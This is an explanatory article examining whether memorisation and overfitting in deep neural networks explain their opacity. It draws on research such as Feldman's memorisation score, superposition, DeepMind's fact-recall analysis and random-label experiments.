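# Overfitting, memorisation and the opacity of deep neural networks

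## The claim, its terms and its rivals

Deep neural networks are the models behind most current artificial intelligence, from image classifiers to chatbots. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by multiplying and adding numbers, layer after layer. Training sets the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, by starting from random values and changing them in small steps until the outputs match a large collection of examples. The trained network often works very well, but its millions or billions of parameters are unlabelled. Opacity is the difficulty of explaining, in terms a person can follow, how these parameters produce the network's outputs.

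One proposed reason that deep neural networks are opaque is that many of their parameters hold nothing of general meaning. Training rewards a network for getting its examples right by any means, including storing the answers to particular examples. A researcher who searched those parameters for concepts would find none, because they hold only traces of individual examples, such as one blurry photograph or one mistyped sentence.

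In its strongest form, the claim is that most opaque parameters encode memorised examples. A more modest form is that memorisation is one of several sources of opacity. The weakest form is only that overfitting and opacity are correlated, so that models which do much better on their training data than on new data tend to be harder to interpret. This correlation could hold even if memorised content made up very little of the network, for instance if narrow training data caused both overfitting and odd internal concepts. Evidence for the correlation is therefore weak support for the strongest form.

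### Who has suggested a link

The phrase "inscrutable matrices", which often stands for the whole problem, began as a complaint about opacity rather than memorisation. An early source is *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, though others may have used the phrase before. He complained that nobody knows what goes on inside "the giant inscrutable matrices and tensors of floating-point numbers" (a matrix is a grid of numbers, and a tensor is the same thing with more dimensions). He added that charts of where a language model directs its attention do not settle whether it was planning to kill anyone. He also guessed that the contents would be alien to human thought even for someone who could see past the numbers. He did not blame overfitting or memorisation in either passage.

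The link to overfitting comes from researchers who were trying to interpret networks. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. They looked for features, the properties of the input that a network represents internally, and found interpretable ones only when they trained on many different levels. This led them to propose the "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are diverse enough. They reasoned that people can only expect to interpret features that are fairly general, and that training with too little variety doesn't favour general features because the network can overfit instead.

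When Hilton and colleagues trained networks on 100 levels, the networks completed 62 to 64% of unseen levels, and two researchers judged between 4 and 53% of the features readable. With 100,000 training levels, the networks completed over 99%, and the researchers judged between 70 and 96% of the features readable. These judgements were subjective, as the wide ranges suggest, and Hilton and colleagues called their hypothesis "highly unproven".

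In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic cited earlier hints of such a link and proposed a mechanism. They found that toy networks trained on few examples represented whole examples internally, while those trained on many represented general features. They suggested that memorisation and overfitting happen when a model operates on "data point features" instead of "generalizing features", but they called this theory naive and expected it to be too simple. Neither group claimed that memorised examples fill most of the unreadable parameters of a large model.

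### What is inside a network

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total. In many networks, it first replaces a negative total with zero. The weights of a layer form a matrix, so a layer that takes in 1,000 numbers and passes on 1,000 has a million weights. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with the input.

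Features are harder to identify. Examples include an edge in an image and the topic of a text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, treats features as the basic units of representation. A network would be fairly easy to interpret if each neuron represented one feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

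Superposition is one explanation for neurons that respond to several features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features. The two activations are coordinates on a plane, and each feature is an arrow of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the current point lies along that feature's arrow, and sets negative readings to zero. If only one feature is present, it reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, which becomes zero. If two features are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well when features rarely occur together. But it makes the network harder for people to interpret, because no neuron stands for a single feature.

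Features also differ in how much of the data they cover. A macrofeature, such as "contains a wheel", applies to many examples, while a microfeature applies to one or a few. The "data point features" of Henighan and colleagues are the extreme case of microfeatures.

### Overfitting and memorisation

A model overfits when it fits patterns in the training data that do not hold for new data. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the error on new data minus the error on the training data. If a classifier mislabels 10 of its 1,000 training images and 150 of 1,000 new ones, its errors are 1% and 15%, and its gap is 14 percentage points. The gap describes the model as a whole and does not identify which images caused it.

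Memorisation concerns single examples. A network memorises when it stores information about a particular training example that the general patterns in the data would not supply. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a number. For a training procedure *A*, a dataset *S* and an example *i* with input *x* and label *y*, the score is

$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

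In words, the score is the probability that a trained model *h* gets the example right when the example was in the training set, minus the same probability when it was left out. Both probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose the example is a photograph of a penguin with the label "bird". Of 100 networks trained with the photograph, 95 label it correctly; of 100 trained without it, 20 do. The score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. For a sparrow the counts might be 99 and 97, for a score of 0.02. Most networks trained on both pictures get both right, but only the penguin's label depends much on whether its photograph was in the training set. Feldman suggested counting a label as memorised when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

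The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* presents this definition as the first formal one and still builds on it. Usage elsewhere is looser. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complained in *Memorization in deep learning* that many papers use "memorisation" as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting", and that "exact memorisation", a measure for language models, is just accuracy.

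Computing the score directly takes a lot of computation because every example needs its own batch of networks trained without it. Estimating the scores of 50,000 examples with a standard deviation below 0.1 would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the score with less computation. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared, for each image, the networks trained on it with those trained without it. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. Memorisation played a much smaller role on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits.

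They also tried a shortcut, retraining only the last layer of a network on each sample, but it completely failed to detect memorised examples, so they concluded that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers. This matters because memorisation confined to the last layer could hardly explain why all the other layers are opaque.

### How the two come apart

Feldman pointed out that the average of his memorisation score over all training examples equals the generalisation gap in expectation, if the new data come from the same source as the training data. The first term of the score averages to the training accuracy. The second term averages, in expectation, to the accuracy on new data, because each example is new to the model tested on it (strictly, this is the accuracy of a model trained on one example fewer). The equality limits how far overfitting and memorisation can differ.

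The classifier with the 14-point gap should have an average score of about 0.14, but that average doesn't show how many images are memorised. Perhaps 140 of its 1,000 training images score 1 and the rest score 0. Or perhaps every image scores 0.14, in which case the model overfits just as much but no image passes the 0.5 mark. Conversely, a dataset of a million examples could include 1,000 fully memorised ones that add only a tenth of a percentage point to the gap.

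Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how defences for machine learning interact, distinguished overfitting from memorisation more sharply. They generated artificial points in two classes, trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and added noise in different places to produce overfitting and memorisation together, each alone, and neither.

| Case | What they did to the data | Generalisation gap | Average memorisation score |
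|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Kept both classes well apart in training and test data | Zero | Zero |
| Overfitting alone | Added noise to the test points, so that some crossed the boundary between the classes | Above zero | Zero |
| Memorisation alone | Added noise to the training points, so that the classes lay close to the boundary | Zero | High |
| Both | Added noise to training and test points | Above zero | High |

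A training point far from the boundary gets the same label whether or not the network trained on it, but the label of a point close to the boundary may depend on whether it was in the training set. Feldman's equality does not apply to either one-sided case, because both rely on test data that differ from the training data. Many people would describe the "overfitting alone" case as a change in the data rather than a fault of the model. Duddu and colleagues wrote that real applications, with their complex data and models, show overfitting and memorisation together.

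Duddu and colleagues noted that generative models overfit little but can still reproduce training records word for word. Wei and colleagues also reported evidence that overfitting does not cause memorisation.

Memorisation can also be harmless, or even useful. In benign overfitting, a model fits the noise in its training data and still does well on new data. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that each memorised oddity distorts the model's predictions only for similar inputs, while its other predictions follow the general pattern.

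Feldman argues that memorisation helps because many datasets have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and many rare ones, some of which appear only once in training. A learning procedure cannot distinguish a single example that is a mistake from one that represents a kind that will appear again, so it has to memorise both to get the useful ones right. In one calculation, Feldman took 50,000 samples from 50,000 possible items, with frequencies that fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the samples appeared only once, and a procedure that failed to fit them would have an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

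Feldman and Zhang then looked for the effect in real data. Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with high memorisation scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were atypical examples, outliers and labelling errors.

### Three senses of opacity

"Hard to read" is just as ambiguous. A person may be unable to simulate the model, which means working through the steps from input to output in a reasonable time. They may be unable to say what a given neuron or weight stands for. Or they may be unable to predict what the model will do with new kinds of input. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, treated simulation and the meaning of individual parts as separate kinds of transparency. He also observed that a deep decision tree, which reaches its answer through a sequence of threshold tests, can be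 less transparent than a compact neural network.

A lookup table pairs each input with its output and has no rule connecting the entries. Anyone can simulate it by finding the right row, and every row has an obvious meaning, but a person who has studied half the rows can't predict what the other half contain. By contrast, anyone can predict the output of a network that adds two numbers perfectly, even if nobody can say what any of its neurons does.

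Memorised content affects each kind of difficulty differently. It makes simulation harder mainly because there is more to simulate. Whether it makes parts harder to name depends on whether "this fires for training image 40,312" counts as a name. If the overfitting is benign, memorised content should make little difference to prediction except near the memorised examples.

### The rival explanations

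Memorisation has at least three competitors as an explanation of opacity. The most prominent is superposition, which holds that the features inside a network are general and meaningful but hard to read because they share neurons. Separating them requires a tool such as a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a few active features at a time). Superposition and memorisation can also occur together. Henighan and colleagues considered a language model that reproduces text verbatim. They argued that using one neuron for each memorised passage, as in a lookup table, would be extremely wasteful, and that passages that never occur together are ideal for overlapping storage. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of the paper made the same point by noting that a feature belonging to one data point is, by definition, the sparsest possible. Superposition is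 therefore a rival to memorisation only when the features sharing neurons are general.

Another possibility is that training produces disorder. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error at that moment. It does not directly favour a tidy network. A network might store the same concept twice in unconnected places, or tangle two unrelated concepts together, and still give correct answers. If so, a neater network with exactly the same outputs could exist, but ordinary training does not find it.

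Another explanation for the opacity is size. A model that predicts text about every subject people write about has to represent a great deal, so any faithful description of it will be long, in whatever format. A commenter on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a 2022 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argued that models built from logic or probability look readable today because they have few parameters, and that they would also be inscrutable if scaled up to billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data.

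Each explanation, taken alone, leads to different expectations about what a researcher would see.

| Explanation | Training data grow, model size fixed | Memorised content removed | Two models behave identically | The model is a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Easier to read, as general features replace stored examples | Much easier to read | About equally hard to read, if they match on the training examples too | Trees that fit noise are harder to read than trees that do not |
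| Superposition of general features | No easier, and perhaps harder as more features compete for the same neurons | Little change, since general features still overlap | Can differ: the model with more room for its features is easier to read | Readable part by part even when it overfits, since each test uses one named input |
| Disordered representations | Little change unless the variety or order of the data alters what training builds | Little change | Can differ greatly, depending on how training reached each one | Depends on how the algorithm grew the tree; a tidier tree with the same outputs may exist |
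| Size and task complexity | No easier, and harder if the task widens | Easier only as far as the model shrinks | Equally hard at equal size, with a limit below which no rewriting helps | A large tree is about as hard to read as a large network |

These comparisons are easy to confound. If the model grows along with the data, the effects of size and memorisation oppose each other, and the net result is hard to interpret. Deleting memorised content usually leaves a smaller model, so an improvement might come from the smaller size alone. Two networks can also agree on every test input even though one has memorised far more training labels, so a fair comparison must also match their behaviour on the training examples, including mislabelled ones.

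## Arguments about whether memorised content can be explained

If memorisation makes networks opaque, there must be a reason why stored examples are harder to explain than general rules. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan et al., 2023), a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the most developed argument for this. The team had tried and failed to explain, neuron by neuron, how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays, and then asked whether a better explanation was possible.

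### Why pure memorisation has no meaningful steps

The argument first distinguishes two kinds of task. In a pure memorisation task, earlier examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. In a generalisation task, earlier examples support rules that also work for new ones.

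A pure memorisation task has, by definition, no relevant macrofeatures, meaning ones that help to determine the answer. If it had one, a learner could use it to make educated guesses about new examples, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. It has only microfeatures, such as "is Michael Jordan", and irrelevant macrofeatures, such as "first name is George".

The activations between a network's input and its output can therefore represent only irrelevant macrofeatures, which don't determine the answer, or mixtures of microfeatures. Researchers who reverse-engineer networks usually hope to find a circuit, a chain of simple operations in which every intermediate result has a meaning. Mixtures of microfeatures have no such meaning, so the only circuit left to find is the lookup table itself.

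Google DeepMind compared a memorisation problem to a question about a gas that depends on the exact position of every molecule. Temperature and pressure are enough to answer most questions about a gas, but not one like this.

The team also showed how to write any neuron as a lookup table if the set of possible inputs is finite. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge can be written as "3 × is LeBron James + 1 × is Aaron Judge", with a term for every other name. Each layer, and the network as a whole, adds up such tables. Training adjusts the tables until their sum is high for the right answer and low for the wrong ones.

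### A worked example

Suppose a coin toss assigns each of eight surnames to basketball or baseball, and a network with three neurons has to recall the results. The table lists each neuron's contribution to the total score, calculated by multiplying the neuron's activation by the weight on its connection to the output. A positive total means basketball and a negative total means baseball.

| Name | Sport | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
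|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Basketball | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Baker | Basketball | 1 | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| Clark | Baseball | 2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Davis | Basketball | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Evans | Baseball | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Foster | Baseball | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Green | Baseball | 3 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| Hughes | Basketball | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The totals are right for all eight names, but no single neuron separates the two sports. Neuron 1 contributes as much for Green, who plays baseball, as for Adams, who plays basketball. Neuron 2 responds mainly to Baker and Evans, who play different sports. The best description a researcher could give of what Neuron 1 detects is the list of values in its column.

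Suppose instead that names beginning with A to D go with basketball and the rest with baseball. One neuron could contribute 2 for each of the first four names, and another −2 for each of the last four. These neurons are lookup tables too, but the first is better described as detecting names that begin with A to D. That description also applies to a ninth name, Brown, whereas the random assignment gives no answer for it.

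Any network can be described as a lookup table, including one that generalises well. Google DeepMind gave the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to vertical edges. Listing its output for every image would describe it exactly, but "vertical edge" is far more useful to a person. In a pure memorisation task, there is no more useful description than the list.

The list can't be made much shorter either. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign eight names to two sports, so singling one out takes 8 bits, one yes-or-no answer for each name. Only 63 descriptions have five bits or fewer, so fewer than a quarter of the assignments can have one that short. In general, a given code can save *k* or more bits on less than a fraction 2^(1−*k*) of the assignments. With 1,000 names, it can save even 20 bits on fewer than one assignment in 500,000. The A-to-D rule, by contrast, takes one short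 sentence however many names it covers.

Facts with more possible answers take more space to store. *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, gives the minimum for storing *F* facts as proportional to *F* log *F* bits. This is expected if each fact has *F* possible answers, since picking one then takes log₂ *F* bits, or 10 bits per fact when there are 1,024 facts. An explanation that reproduces all the answers must contain at least this much information, however well the researcher understands the network.

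### Objections to the argument

The argument shows that pure memorisation has no short explanation, but a long explanation can still be readable. If the network in the example had eight neurons instead of three, each could respond to a single name, one for Adams, another for Baker and so on. The coin tosses would be just as random, but anyone could read the network entry by entry. The three-neuron version is confusing because eight names share three neurons, which is called superposition, and this makes the individual parts hard to name.

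Researchers may also be able to interpret the result of a lookup without understanding the lookup itself, which may be enough for many purposes. Once a network has retrieved "plays basketball", for example, it has a macrofeature that many athletes share and that later layers can use. A researcher who finds this feature can tell what the network has recalled. Google DeepMind left such features out of the argument because they become available only after the lookup.

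The lookup might even follow a procedure that someone could describe. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) presents a layer constructed to store facts as pairs of keys and values. The layer compares an incoming query with every key, multiplies each value by its key's similarity to the query, and adds up the results. If the query matches a stored key, that key's similarity is large and the others are small, so the sum is close to the right value. The same procedure retrieves every fact, although a full explanation would still have to list the keys and values. Ordinary training may not produce a layer that follows such a simple procedure.

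Google DeepMind considered looking for this sort of structure in trained networks. One hypothesis was that each neuron makes a weak prediction, unrelated to the others, and the network adds up the predictions. But whenever the team ruled out one such hypothesis, many similar ones remained, often harder to test. It was also unclear how the answer would be useful if the intermediate states still had no meaning. Another approach the team suggested was tracing a model's outputs to the training examples that influenced them, which would explain why the model gives an answer rather than how.

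In the worst case, a network would hash its inputs before looking them up. A hash function turns an input into a code that has no useful relation to the input's meaning, so similar inputs can get very different codes. For instance, adding up the alphabet positions of the letters in an athlete's name and taking the remainder after division by 11 turns "Adams" into 5 and "Adam" into 8. A second step then finds the sport listed under that code. A programmer could write this hash function in one line, but if training produced a hash from arbitrary weights, there might be no short description of either step.

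Most real tasks involve more than pure memorisation, and Google DeepMind described many of them as "memorisation with rules of thumb". For example, adding "s" gives the right plural for most English nouns, but a learner has to memorise "children". Facts can also be related, so that knowing one helps with the next and storing them together takes less space. In these tasks it makes sense to look for macrofeatures behind the rule, and the limits on explanation apply only to the exceptions. Even the athlete task was not quite pure memorisation, because the last part of an athlete's name gives some clue to the sport.

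### Why accurate models may need exceptions

Better training might make networks easier to explain if they could do without memorised exceptions. Feldman's long-tail argument is a reason to doubt that they can. Feldman assumes that a learner does poorly on any kind of example, such as a rare species of bird, until it has seen at least one. Suppose a training set of *n* examples contains only one of some kind. If that kind makes up about 1/*n* of all data, memorising the example improves accuracy by roughly 1/*n*. If it is far rarer, memorising the example gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to show which case applies.

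For the simplest version of his model, Feldman proved a lower bound on the expected error:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{number of once-seen examples misfitted}$$

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of an item, given that it appeared exactly once. In his calculation with 50,000 items, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses the labels of samples seen once gets a tenth of them right, which accounts for the loss of about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47). The best achievable error in that case is about 15%.

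The argument extends to some wrong labels. If an example is unlike anything else in the data, the learner's best guess is that its label is correct. But if many similar examples have a different label, the learner can infer the right answer from them, and memorising the mistake may do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* adds that memorisation may hurt when the error rate is high, and that it is unclear how well the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

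Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by looking for memorised training images that help with particular test images. They counted a pair when including the training image raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 2.9% of the test images, and most of those test images depended on only one training image. The two images in a pair usually looked alike. The strongest effects mostly came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but such pairs were a minority.

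On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they removed the training images that belonged to such pairs. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set, and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the test images in the pairs. Those test images accounted for nearly all of the overall drop in accuracy.

The pairs account for only a small part of what the networks memorised. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, but there were only 1,015 pairs. The other memorised images may be useless, may help with images that were not in the test set, or may have effects too small to detect.

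These results weaken the case that memorised content is meaningless. If a memorised photograph of a penguin helps a network to label another penguin, the network has stored something more general than one photograph. It has stored a small macrofeature based on a single example, and a researcher could reasonably call it "penguin". Feldman's score can be equally high for a mislabelled photograph that doesn't help the network label others, so a high score is weak evidence that the stored content has no general meaning.

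*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) tested the long-tail theory on language tasks, and the survey counts its results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

Preventing memorisation can reduce accuracy. Feldman cites experiments with differentially private training, which strictly limits how much any one example can affect the model. Models trained this way reached 98% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, compared with 99.2% without the privacy limits. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they reached 82.7%, compared with 92.8%. Some of the loss may come from the noise that private training adds, but the examples these models get wrong tend to be outliers or atypical cases,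 as the long-tail theory predicts.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

In Feldman's argument, exceptions are worth storing because they may help with new data. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied exceptions that never help with new data but that the model must recall anyway. Each input *x* in their model is a list of *d* random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a fixed rule,

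$$y=\operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{w_\star\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where *w*⋆ is a hidden list of weights. With probability ε, the label is a coin toss, which they call a fact. The learner isn't told which labels are facts. Farné and colleagues measure how well it applies the rule to new inputs, and how many of the facts it can recall.

In the training data, these facts look exactly like label noise, because in both cases a label disagrees with the rule with probability ε/2. The only difference is what people want from the model. Someone who cares only about new inputs would be happy for it to ignore the coin tosses, but someone who will ask for the same facts again needs it to store them. Memorised content is therefore not automatically a defect, even when it has no general pattern.

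A linear model, which can only weight its inputs and add them up, can't both learn the hidden rule and memorise the facts well. Even if it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half of the facts wrong. Farné and colleagues compared the linear model with kernel methods, which give every training example a weight and classify a new input by its similarity to all of them. These methods have enough capacity to store every fact.

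How well a kernel method does both jobs depends on two quantities. The strength of its linear part, μ₁, governs how well it learns the rule, and the strength of its nonlinear part, μ⋆, governs how easily it stores facts. If training minimises the squared error, the ideal balance is

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1$$

This ratio is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts and 1.45 when 20% are. At the ideal balance, the model recalls every fact and also applies the rule as well as any of these kernels can. With a stronger linear part, it can match that accuracy on the rule only with regularisation (a penalty on large weights), which makes it forget some of the facts. With a weaker linear part, it recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

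In one setting with 10% facts, squared-error training reached a lowest error of 20.8% on new inputs, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner. The difference matters more with large datasets. When the data contain facts, the error of these kernel methods falls in proportion to 1/√α, where α is the number of examples per input dimension, while the best possible learner's error falls in proportion to 1/α. The 1/√α rate is proven for squared error and conjectured for the other loss studied. Whether a neural network could reach the faster rate and still recall the facts is an open question.

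Farné and colleagues also trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, using 6,144 photographs that included 1,228 cars with random labels. They froze all but the last layer of each network and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. When the frozen layers had random, untrained weights, the version that did best on new photographs of cats and dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels. When the frozen layers came from a trained four-layer network, the best version still reproduced every car label.

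This suggests that a network can store exceptions without damaging the rule, so a researcher might be able to explain the rule and list the exceptions separately. The evidence for that is limited, though, because cars look very different from cats and dogs, which may have made the exceptions easy to keep apart. The experiment also tested what the last layer could extract, not whether a person could understand the features it used.

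### Good, bad and ugly memorisation

Memorising exceptions can distort the general rule a model learns. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, illustrated this with a task in which one number determines the true answer. The training answers include some noise, and each input also contains its own random extra numbers. The researchers trained three models to fit the noisy answers almost exactly, changing only the size of the extra numbers.

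| Type of memorisation | Typical size of the extra numbers | What the model learns | Performance on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.0001 | The true curve, with the noise stored through the extra numbers | Good |
| Bad | 0.001 | Part of the true curve, with the extra numbers used to fit the rest | Poor |
| Ugly | 0 | A contorted curve that passes through the noisy answers | Very poor |

The three models would probably be hard to explain in different ways. For the good one, a researcher could describe the true curve and add a list of corrections. The bad one would contain only part of a rule to find. In the ugly one, the corrections have bent the curve itself, so there is no separate list to remove.

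Bayat and colleagues showed how memorisation can stop a network from learning a rule it could otherwise learn. For example, a network might be trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. The background is easier to learn than the animal, so the network learns it first. If the network can't memorise the remaining 10%, its errors on them push it to learn what the animals look like. If it can memorise them, its training error falls to zero and it never learns this. In their simplified version of this problem, a linear model that could memorise classified almost all new examples by the background.

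The argument about pure memorisation doesn't apply to this case, because the task has a relevant macrofeature, the animal, but the network stores individual exceptions instead. A researcher who finds memorised content therefore can't conclude that the task had no general rule to learn. Different training might have produced a network with more meaningful features.

Bayat and colleagues developed a training method to discourage memorisation by putting more emphasis on examples that a model gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. In one comparison on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 72.6% to 88.1%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4%. The method also lowered memorisation scores, so reducing memorisation helped with the images that mattered most for learning the right rule.

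### How much of a real network is pure lookup?

These arguments don't establish how much of a real network consists of content with no general meaning. The argument about pure memorisation applies to whatever part of a network does pure lookup, but it doesn't give the size of that part. In the Rules-and-Facts model, the researchers set the share of facts rather than measuring it. Feldman and Zhang measured real networks, but their 32% figure for ImageNet is a share of the training images, not of the parameters, and it includes rare images that help the network classify new ones.

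A network with 25 million parameters might memorise arbitrary labels for 400,000 photographs, with each label being one of 1,000 classes. Each label takes about 10 bits, so together they take about 4 million bits, or less than a fifth of a bit per parameter. In principle, the labels could fit in a small part of the network, but training doesn't have to store them efficiently and could spread them across every weight.

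## Experiments that vary how much a network must memorise

If memorisation makes networks opaque, a network that has to memorise more should be harder to interpret. Researchers can test this by training the same network on different versions of a dataset and comparing the internals of the trained networks. Some experiments replace a share of the labels with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising them. Others limit the variety of the training data, so that a network can succeed by memorising particular examples instead of learning a general rule.

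Because researchers change only the data, these experiments can show that the data caused a difference between the networks. Most of them use small models, since training a small model many times takes little compute. They can't show that memorisation is the main cause of opacity in a large model trained on vast and varied data. Training a network to fit 50,000 random labels shows what heavy memorisation does, but not how much of it happens in ordinary training.

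### Fitting random labels

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Then they replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again. The networks still fitted at least 99.3% of the training labels, and training took at most a few times longer. Their accuracy on new photographs fell to about 10%, the same as guessing.

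| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 10.61% |

Inception is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true labels with random ones, its generalisation gap rose from 14 to 90 percentage points, although they kept its size and training method the same. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels on about a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. It still fitted about 90% when they used the usual safeguards against overfitting.

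They also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels for *n* examples, where *d* is the number of values in each input. For 50,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, this comes to about 103,000 parameters, less than a tenth as many as any network in the table has.

The labels have to be completely random for this design to work, so some will be right by chance. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains that if the researchers always picked a wrong label, a photograph labelled "cat" would never show a cat, and a network could use this as a clue instead of memorising.

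Zhang and colleagues measured the networks' behaviour and didn't try to interpret their parts. They showed that a network which normally learns general patterns can also memorise 50,000 arbitrary answers, so its size alone doesn't reveal whether it has learned patterns or memorised answers. Decision trees and forests can fit random labels too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the ongoing debate about why models flexible enough to do this generalise at all.

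### General patterns come first

Networks that can memorise everything don't necessarily do so when the labels are real. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one test, they trained a network from 100 random starting points, for a single pass through the data each time, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network almost always got some examples right and others wrong, as expected if some fit shared patterns better than others. When they replaced the images with random noise, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict.

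Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted the training data, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The networks learned the general patterns first and memorised the random labels afterwards.

Wei and colleagues consider the evidence for this order sufficient and explain it by how training works. Each example pushes the weights in some direction. Correctly labelled photographs of the same class push in similar directions, so their effects add up quickly, while randomly labelled photographs push in conflicting directions and their effects largely cancel out early in training.

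Arpit and colleagues also measured how complicated the networks' decisions became. They searched for tiny changes to an image, of at most 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, that would change the predicted class. The share of images with such a change was higher in networks trained on noise, and it grew sharply while a network was fitting the random labels. This makes a network harder to predict, which is one sense of opacity. It is weaker evidence about whether a person could name what the neurons represent. The researchers did not try to interpret a network at its peak and again after it had memorised the noise, which would have been a more direct test.

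Two other findings by Arpit and colleagues suggest that memorising noise needn't damage the general patterns a network learns. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, made it much harder for networks to fit random labels but hardly affected their accuracy on real data. On noisy versions of MNIST, larger networks did better on new images than smaller ones. Arpit and colleagues suggested that the extra capacity let a network store the noise without disturbing the general patterns, although they saw no such benefit for random labels on CIFAR-10.

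### Dependence on single units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with varying shares of random labels. They then switched off more and more units by setting their activations to zero. (A unit here is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, the full set of outputs from one filter.) Networks that had memorised random labels lost their training accuracy faster than those trained on true labels. In a second test, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they were also more sensitive to random noise added to every unit.

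Morcos and colleagues had expected this because arbitrary answers have no short description. A network that memorises them should use more of its capacity, so damage to any part is more likely to impair its performance.

The same difference appeared without any random labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data, changing only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best were more robust to losing units than the five that generalised worst. Among 192 other networks with different training settings, the correlation between this robustness and test accuracy was 0.914. These results link robustness to overfitting as well as to forced memorisation, but only by correlation, since the differences in learning rate could have affected both robustness and generalisation.

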